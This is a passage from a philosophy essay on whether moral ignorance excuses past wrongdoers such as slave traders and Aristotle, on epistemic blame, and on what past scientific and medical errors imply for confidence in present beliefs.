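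Moody-Adams's explanation fits Aristotle better. He owned slaves, knew the objection, and accepted the part about prisoners of war, but he did not go on to a conclusion that would have disturbed his own household.

Arpaly thinks some false moral beliefs are honest mistakes. Immanuel Kant and many others believed masturbation was gravely wrong, and this belief led people to treat children cruelly. Yet most who held it had nothing to gain from it. They had learned it from others and never heard anyone question it, just as most people acquire their factual beliefs. Most people would get a well-known probability puzzle wrong, although they could in principle solve it by thought alone, and some moral truths may be equally hard to work out.

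### Whether honest moral ignorance excuses

Elizabeth Harman rejects step 3 of Rosen's argument. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), she argues that people ought to believe the moral truths relevant to their actions and can be blameworthy for not believing them, even if they have inquired carefully.

Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, defend a similar view, which they call the Asymmetry Thesis. If you put arsenic in a guest's tea because you blamelessly mistook it for sugar, you have a good excuse. But they say that if an employer knows exactly how much she harms her workers and doesn't see that this is wrong, her ignorance does little or nothing to excuse her. They argue that morality requires people to care about their workers, and that it would be strange if it condemned only those who hurt others while believing they were doing wrong.

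They see no good reason to accept step 2. In their version of the argument, a woman called Agnes does something wrong without believing that it is wrong. Under step 2, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance. But people can be to blame for an act without being to blame for every condition they are in when they act. Agnes is not to blame for being born after the death of Moses, for example, but that doesn't excuse anything she does. Defenders of Rosen therefore have to explain why ignorance of right and wrong is different.

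Alvarez and Littlejohn imagine that you have written a list of ten things you ought to do today. Your guardian angel tells you that one of them is actually forbidden and offers to say which. You have no more reason to suspect one than another, so you stop believing that you ought to do any of them, but you decline the angel's help and do all ten. You never believe that any particular task is wrong, yet you seem to be to blame. This is a problem for the view that people are to blame only for acts they believe to be wrong at the time. Rosen can reply that you did wrong knowingly when you refused the angel's help, whereas the Hittite lord was never offered such help.

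Arpaly agrees that even honest moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing, and uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn as an example. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when the chance comes he can't do it. Arpaly supposes that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself. If so, Huck deserves praise for responding to the right reasons, even though he thinks he is doing wrong. If people can deserve praise without knowing they are doing right, it is hard to see why they can't deserve blame without knowing they are doing wrong.

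The best reply to Rosen seems to be that the Hittite lord could see the distress of the families he was separating, even though he falsely believed he was entitled to separate them. But how much blame he deserves also depends on how hard it was for him to see that he was doing wrong. Today almost everyone learns in childhood that slavery is wrong, so a modern slave trader deserves much more blame for the same acts.

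### Why it is hard to blame people in the past

In *Does Moral Ignorance Excuse?*, Levy asks what follows if past slave traders knew that slavery was wrong. If Edward Colston, a seventeenth-century English slave trader and philanthropist, knew it was wrong, we need to explain how he could take part in it.

One explanation is that people then were worse than we are. If we are better because we are richer, communicate more easily or live under institutions we can trust, then neither we nor they are responsible for the difference, which seems to excuse them. Without any such explanation, the difference is a mystery. Another possibility is that we are no better, and would also exploit people if we could get away with it. In that case, Levy says, we are in no position to blame them. He still condemns what the slave traders did and thinks it is reason enough to remove their statues.

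Levy's argument about our position applies only to us, so even if we have no right to blame Colston, the people he enslaved had every right to. One reader of the essay suggested that past conditions might reduce a person's blame without removing it. Levy replied that this sometimes happens, but that people who put up statues to slave traders can't have taken the objections to slavery very seriously.

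Ignorance may not be the main reason people go easy on the common wrongs of an age. Arpaly describes Vera, a vegan who thinks that eating meat is a serious wrong. Vera believes that most of her friends know this and simply don't want to give up their favourite foods, yet she isn't angry with them. We may likewise forgive a grandfather for the prejudices of his generation because they were so common.

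### Beliefs that oppression sustains

Many people who suffer under an unjust system also believe in it. Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) describes Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband regularly beats her. Her parents, elders and friends all say that a disobedient wife deserves to be beaten. Nobody she knows has ever disagreed, and after thinking carefully, she agrees.

Srinivasan says that Radha has an excuse for this belief but is not justified in holding it. She thinks the belief is unjustified because Radha lives under a *bad ideology*, a set of false beliefs that both support oppression and depend on it, and this ideology cuts her off from the truth. An enslaved person who came to accept Aristotle's theory would be in the same position.

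This challenges internalists, who judge a belief from the believer's own perspective and so usually say that the thinker deceived by a demon is justified. Like that thinker, Radha seems to have done the best she could with misleading evidence. So either she is justified too, which Srinivasan finds hard to accept, or internalists must explain how the two cases differ.

Srinivasan also describes cases in which a belief seems justified without support from the believer's perspective. Charles, a working-class fellow of an Oxford college, can reliably detect snobbery and believes his colleagues are snobs. The head of the college, who has a similar background, tells him he is being oversensitive. Charles has no answer but keeps his belief, and Srinivasan thinks he is still justified.

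Some internalists think that moral truths, like mathematical ones, can be known by reflection alone. They can reply that Radha already has what she needs to see that she does not deserve the beatings, whereas no amount of thought would reveal the demon.

In *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) argues that the two cases are not alike. The deceived thinker seems justified because someone in an ordinary world could have exactly the same experiences and be right. But nobody could be exactly like Radha and deserve the beatings, since two people in identical circumstances must deserve the same treatment. Johnson King adds that internalism requires only that people with the same inner lives be equally justified, which leaves open how justified they are. If Radha has done her best to find out the truth, Johnson King is willing to call her somewhat justified.

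Johnson King responds to the case of Charles with one in which the ideology works in two directions. Alice, who is white, senses that Liam, a black colleague, is dismissive towards her because she is a woman. Liam replies that people often wrongly see black men as aggressive, and reminds her of times he went out of his way to be polite. If Alice dismisses this simply because she trusts her own impressions, her belief seems unjustified, even if she is right about Liam.

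Srinivasan's view also has an uncomfortable consequence, which she accepts. Suppose a man expects his wife to be submissive, and she becomes submissive because of how he treats her. His belief about her is now reliably true, so an externalist may have to call it justified. Similarly, a slave owner who never lets his slaves learn to read would be justified in believing that they can't read, though he would still be wrong to conclude that they were slaves by nature.

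Radha's case gives people a reason to say exactly what they mean by "justified", though it does not refute internalism. Radha reasoned as well as anyone could from what she had heard, which came from people who benefited from her belief or had suffered under it themselves. A defender of slavery who belonged to the class of masters deserves less credit. On Johnson King's view, people who have reason to think that they hold a dominant position should give extra weight to what those below them say, and nothing in the *Politics* suggests that Aristotle asked any slaves what they thought.

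### Blaming the dead

If blame is a way of telling wrongdoers that they did wrong or of getting them to improve, there seems to be no point in blaming the dead. *Blaming the dead* (Jefferson, 2024) discusses a widow in a novel who learns that her late husband was unfaithful. Michael McKenna's account makes sense of her blaming him, because he thinks blaming the dead is fitting when we would respond that way if they were alive to face us. Jefferson thinks McKenna's account suits the widow better than the crowd that threw the slave trader Edward Colston's statue into Bristol harbour in 2020.

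In *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Jefferson says that people who condemn the long dead are mostly telling the living what their own values are. She uses this to explain why the racism of David Hume and Kant angers people more than Aristotle's defence of slavery does. Racism and the effects of colonial rule persist, but most people can't connect any present injustice with Aristotle. There is some connection, though, since the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory of slavery around 1550 to defend the conquest of the Americas.

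Jefferson accepts that this kind of blame turns Hume into a symbol and isn't really about how guilty he was, so we need a different account to decide whether the dead deserve blame. Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, argues that they can. Fazeli holds that wrongdoers remain blameworthy as long as they deserve some harm they have not yet received. This can continue after death because, Fazeli thinks, people still exist in one sense, as bearers of interests, and a setback to those interests can harm them. The loss of a statue might then reduce the harm Colston still deserves. Anyone who assumes, as Jefferson does, that the dead no longer exist will not accept this account.

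### Blaming someone for a belief

The blame discussed so far has mostly been for acts. Cameron Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* describes epistemic blame as a response to someone's failure as a thinker, not to the resulting harm. For example, Susan may blame her colleague Max for getting all his information about Prince Harry's love life from unreliable tabloids, although he has done nothing immoral. Some philosophers deny that this is a separate kind of blame. Hazlett (2024) argues in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame* that only actions can deserve blame, though a person can rightly be ashamed of a belief.

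Those who think epistemic blame exists disagree about what it is. Some identify it with resentment or indignation, which seems too strong in Max's case. Jessica Brown connects it with a wish that the person had not believed badly. Boult starts from the relationship between people who rely on one another for information. They expect each other to think responsibly and intend to trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. For Boult, blaming someone epistemically means judging that they have fallen short of these expectations and changing one's own expectations and intentions toward them accordingly, usually by trusting them less.

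Heil (2025) argues in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures* that trusting someone less is not a form of blame. Suppose a woman with dementia believes an email from a fraudster who claims to be a prince. Her son will trust her judgment about money less, but he does not blame her. Heil compares this to a court taking away a driving licence, which protects other people whether or not the driver was at fault. We also stop trusting people who are to blame for their errors, so the precaution is easy to mistake for blame.

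Boult replies that a failure calls for blame only if it shows something about how a person regards those who rely on them, which an excused failure like the woman's does not. Heil objects that careless thinkers rarely mean anyone harm and usually believe they are reasoning well. He seems right that a loss of trust is not enough for blame. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, takes a middle position. His character Doug lives in a community whose leaders have cut off all evidence of climate change. Doug researches the subject diligently and concludes that climate change isn't real. Buckley thinks others can hold Doug responsible by trusting him less on this subject, without blaming him.

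These accounts help separate blaming Aristotle for owning slaves from blaming him for believing in natural slavery. To judge him for owning slaves, we would ask what he did to other people and whether his ignorance excuses it. To judge his belief, we would ask how he handled his evidence, whether or not he owned slaves. He accepted an objection that removed most of his support and kept the belief anyway. On Brown's account, a reader blames him for this if they judge that he should have done better and wish that he had.

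The reader may also trust Aristotle less, but only partly for the reason Heil gives, which is that we withdraw trust to guard against a person's future errors. Aristotle will not make any more errors, but people still learn from his books. Someone who has seen how he argued about slaves therefore has reason to be careful with what he says about women, whose capacity to deliberate he also thought defective.

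Like Doug, the Hittite lord had nobody around him who could have told him he was wrong. On Boult's account, it is hard to see how anyone could epistemically blame him now, because nobody relies on his word and so there is no trust to withdraw, though people can still blame him morally for selling people's children.

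## What past errors imply for present beliefs

Many of the people in the earlier cases had good reasons for their false beliefs and could not have discovered the error by examining their reasoning. People today are in the same position, because a justified false belief feels just like a justified true one. Past errors may therefore be a reason to doubt what we believe now. Philosophers have developed this argument most fully for scientific theories.

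### Successful theories that were false

The novelist Leo Tolstoy made a version of this argument in 1893, when he predicted that later generations would see some of the science of his day much as his own saw medieval scholasticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how French scientists answered such attacks. The physiologist Charles Richet argued that pessimists had a poor record too. In 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but chemists did so within forty years.

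The modern argument is against *scientific realism*, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true. Realists often say that it would be a miracle if false theories predicted so much so well. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan replied that many false theories had been successful, meaning that they explained many kinds of thing and their predictions came true. His list of twelve includes the theories that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes illness, that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that heat is a fluid called caloric.

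Laudan's best example is the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory made the startling prediction that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, and experimenters found the spot. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, yet physicists now believe it doesn't exist. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every highly successful past theory whose central objects exist, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose central objects don't.

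Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, separates two conclusions that people draw from lists of successful past theories that turned out to be false. The modest conclusion is that success is not a reliable sign of truth. This is an undercutting defeater for the realist's reasoning, and Saatsi thinks it is all Laudan needed. The bold conclusion, a rebutting defeater, is that present theories are probably false. It requires the further premises that present theories are not relevantly different from past ones and that we have no better sign of truth than success.

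### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported about as well as their own theories, including the alternatives that later replaced those theories. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

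Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but they can rule out only the rivals someone has thought of. Suppose the evidence makes a theory 90 per cent likely, assuming the truth is among the theories considered. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it isn't, the theory's probability is only 63 per cent (0.9 × 0.7). Nobody can measure that chance directly, so Stanford estimates it from history and concludes that it is often large.

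His argument fits some cases better than others. A Babylonian exorcist could not have weighed the germ theory of disease against demons, because nobody had thought of it. But Tycho Brahe knew Copernicus's theory, Farr had read Snow, and researchers had suggested that bacteria cause ulcers long before most specialists believed it. In these cases the right theory was already known, and the difficulty was in judging it. Magnus (2009) similarly concludes that the problem of unconceived alternatives explains why science falls short when it does, but supports doubt about only some theories.

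### Whether the sample is fair

Laudan chose his theories because they had succeeded and then failed, so his list cannot show how often successful theories fail. Moti Mizrahi tried to avoid this problem by collecting 124 instances of "theory" from various sources and drawing 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the 40, were still debating 12 per cent, and accepted 72 per cent.

This sample has only 40 theories, so the true share of abandoned ones could easily be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. Recent sources probably mention surviving theories more often than forgotten ones. And the dispute is about whether currently accepted theories are true, which scientists' acceptance of them doesn't show.

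Critics also complain that Laudan's examples all date from before the twentieth century. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that the volume of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so the discarded theories come from roughly the first 5 per cent of all the science ever done. He says the most successful theories of the past 50 to 80 years have hardly changed.

Brad Wray replies that people could have argued the same way in 1890 or 1950. If the volume of work doubles every 20 years, then at any date half of it is less than 20 years old and 95 per cent is less than about 86 years old. A physicist in 1890 could have cited this growth as a reason to trust the ether theory. The philosopher Stathis Psillos, who wrote the encyclopedia article, answers that Wray treats every period as equally far from the truth, although later scientists may have much better evidence. That is a fair answer, but it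 means that confidence should rest on the evidence rather than the volume of work. Scientists have also had less time to find errors in recent theories.

Another sampling problem is that the failures may be concentrated in a few fields. Marc Lange imagines someone joining a ten-member board that has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. The newcomer might expect most members to leave soon, but perhaps nine have served throughout and one seat has changed hands 240 times. Saatsi points out that this doesn't affect Laudan's modest conclusion, which isn't a prediction about which theories scientists will replace. But someone deciding which present beliefs to doubt should look at each field's record.

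### When true theories are rare

In *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* (2001), Peter Lewis argues that success could be an excellent sign of truth even if most successful past theories were false. This can happen if true theories used to be rare. Similarly, Yudkowsky's patient probably wasn't sick despite testing positive, because few patients were sick. In the invented numbers below, every true theory succeeds, and so does one in twenty false theories.

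| Period | True theories | False theories | Successful and true | Successful and false | Share of successful theories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 1,200 | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| Present, if truth is now common | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| Present, if truth is still rare | 100 | 12,000 | 100 | 600 | 86% |

The first row matches Laudan's ratio of six to one, though success is an equally reliable sign of truth in all three rows. Lewis is therefore right that Laudan's ratio does not establish even the modest conclusion. But a realist who wants to trust present theories has to show that we are in the second row rather than the third, and success alone cannot show this.

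Saatsi doubts that anyone could fill in such a table, because there is no sensible way to count theories that were both false and unsuccessful. The count might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. Adding another 1,200 failed proposals to the first row would halve the rate at which false theories succeed, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, even though the successful theories would be the same.

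Realists face the same difficulty. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* discusses Colin Howson's charge that the main argument for realism ignores how common true theories are, and finds Psillos's defence of that argument inadequate.

### Theories that were nearly right

Realists also reply that many discarded theories were approximately true, as Asimov said of the flat earth. Their best example is Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit turns by about 574 arcseconds a century. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these, and Einstein's theory explains the remaining 43. Einstein required his theory to give nearly the same results as Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low.

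Even the ether theory contained equations that physicists kept. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which physicists still use without the ether. The mathematician Henri Poincaré concluded around 1900 that a good theory's equations survive, though its account of what lies behind them may not. John Worrall revived this view, now called *structural realism*, in 1989.

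Laudan objected that nobody had defined "approximately true" well enough to show that approximately true theories would predict well. He added that no theory can be nearly true if its central object doesn't exist. Stanford objects that we decide which parts of an old theory were true by comparing them with our own theories, and he suspects that we then credit its success to those same parts. Psillos replies that scientists can identify the sources of success independently, as Einstein did when he credited Newton's law of attraction with explaining most of Mercury's motion.

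Psillos seems right about Newton, but his reply is weaker for theories about hidden causes. Dana Tulodziecki has offered the miasma theory of disease as a counterexample. The theory led Farr to his elevation law for cholera, which fitted the deaths well even though foul air did not cause them. Among our own beliefs, carefully measured patterns are therefore usually more likely to last than the accepted explanations of them.

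### What present evidence adds

John Norton's *Small-r realism* (2025) argues that scientific evidence can be very strong but never conclusive, and that we can judge its strength only one science at a time. His longer chapter of the same name (2026) contrasts the expansion of the universe, which has strong support, with theories of quantum gravity, which remain speculative. Norton sees past failures as a reason for caution, but thinks they cannot outweigh evidence that a pessimist about science hasn't examined. It would be absurd to tell an astronomer to doubt that the planets circle the sun because Ptolemy thought they circled the earth.

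Norton adds that the pessimist's argument undermines itself. It is a rather weak inference from past cases, so anyone who distrusts the best inferences in science should distrust this one more. This objection works against the bold conclusion but is less effective against the modest one, because Laudan can use the realist's own standards to show that they lead to problems.

Norton is right that we can infer little from a general record of error about a theory with excellent evidence of its own. But he also accepts that classical physics had very strong support before relativity and quantum theory replaced it, so strong support sometimes misleads even careful people. Timothy Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, gives more weight to the challenges to realism and defends "Socratic scientific realism", the view that science seeks truth, but that no one has to believe present theories have reached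 it.

### Counting errors in medicine

Past errors are easier to count in medicine, because researchers can list the trials that tested treatments already in use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of them, the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result known as a *medical reversal*. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

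*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 3,017 trials, of which only 1,644 tested established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* did the same for cancer treatment between 2009 and 2018.

| Review | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
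|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

When the first review appeared, Advisory Board (2013) reported that about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective. The review doesn't show this, because researchers are more likely to test a treatment they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 practices are useless, and that researchers test the 100 they find most doubtful, which include 40 of the useless ones. The trials would reverse 40 per cent of the practices tested, although only 5 per cent of all practices are useless. The bias could also run the other way if doctors avoid testing treatments they like.

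A reversal isn't always final. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, supported 209 of their 396 reversals. Reviews of another 109 were inconclusive, and the other 78 had no systematic review. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established even if only some doctors used it.

National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in stroke patients, although few trials had studied patients who had just had a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 such patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. The stockings also caused harm, as 5 per cent of wearers had problems such as skin damage, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Doctors had reason to think that a treatment that seemed to help other patients would help these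 patients too, but a belief based on that kind of inference deserves less confidence than one tested directly.

### A hundred beliefs, some of them false

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the *preface paradox*, in which an author has checked and believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

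Suppose a person has 100 independent beliefs and is 95 per cent sure of each. If that confidence is accurate, about five of the beliefs will be false, and the chance that all of them are true is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. The belief that at least one is false is therefore 99.4 per cent likely to be true, which makes it better supported than any of the hundred.

These beliefs lead to a contradiction only if we accept the rule that a person who is justified in believing each of several things is justified in believing them all together. It seems best to reject this rule for long lists. If someone is 95 per cent confident in each of several independent beliefs, thirteen of them are slightly more likely than not to all be true, but fourteen are not. The drawback of rejecting the rule is that the conclusion of a long argument can then be much less certain than any of its premises.

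Another solution is to apply Pollock's advice about the lottery and believe only that each statement is very probable. But someone who did this consistently would have to give up plain belief in nearly everything, including what they had carefully checked. The factive view is no more helpful. If only true beliefs are justified, about 95 of the hundred are, but the person can't tell which.

The figure of 0.6 per cent holds only if the beliefs are independent. If all hundred instead come from one textbook that is either entirely right, with a probability of 95 per cent, or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true is 95 per cent. The expected number of false beliefs is still five. Scientific errors often occur together in this way, because many beliefs can depend on one theory, as beliefs about light once depended on the ether.

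Giving up a hundred beliefs that are each 95 per cent likely to be true would avoid about five errors and lose about 95 truths. Norton makes the same point with a 20-year-old who can expect to live another 20,319 days. If she assumes every morning that she will survive the day, she will be wrong once. But if an error does more than nineteen times as much harm as a true belief does good, as a mistake about the dose of a dangerous drug might, 95 per cent confidence isn't enough to act on.

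### How much to doubt

Past errors are most informative about present beliefs of the same kind. If someone is 95 per cent sure of each of a set of beliefs, checks a fair sample of 100 and finds that twelve are false, she should be only about 88 per cent sure of each of the rest. A doctor who learns how often trials have reversed established treatments should also be less sure of a treatment that nobody has tested, but she can't work out exactly how much less, because the treatments tested were not a fair sample.

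People should probably be less confident in some other kinds of belief too. One is an explanation that was accepted mainly because nobody could think of a better one. Another is a belief whose many supporters all rely on the same evidence, as most specialists did when they blamed ulcers on acid. A third is a sweeping claim that people trust only because nobody has refuted it, like some of the mathematical conjectures that failed. Beliefs that suit the people who hold them also deserve suspicion, as Aristotle's did.

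Doubt of this kind is also a reason to look for defeaters, especially when looking takes little effort and a mistake would have serious consequences. The search should target a particular weakness. A believer can ask what the evidence would look like if the belief were false, and whether they could have detected the difference with the method they used.

The record of past errors does not justify giving up any particular belief. The author of the preface knows that the book contains mistakes, but this knowledge applies equally to every sentence, so the author needs evidence about a specific sentence to justify cutting it and keeping the others.

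Past errors give little support to any particular rival theory. Suppose they persuade someone to lower their confidence in an accepted theory from 95 to 90 per cent. The probability that the theory is false doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, but it is divided among all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of. A rival that accounts for a fiftieth of it rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Flat-earthers are right that scientists have been wrong before, but this barely improves the case for a flat earth.
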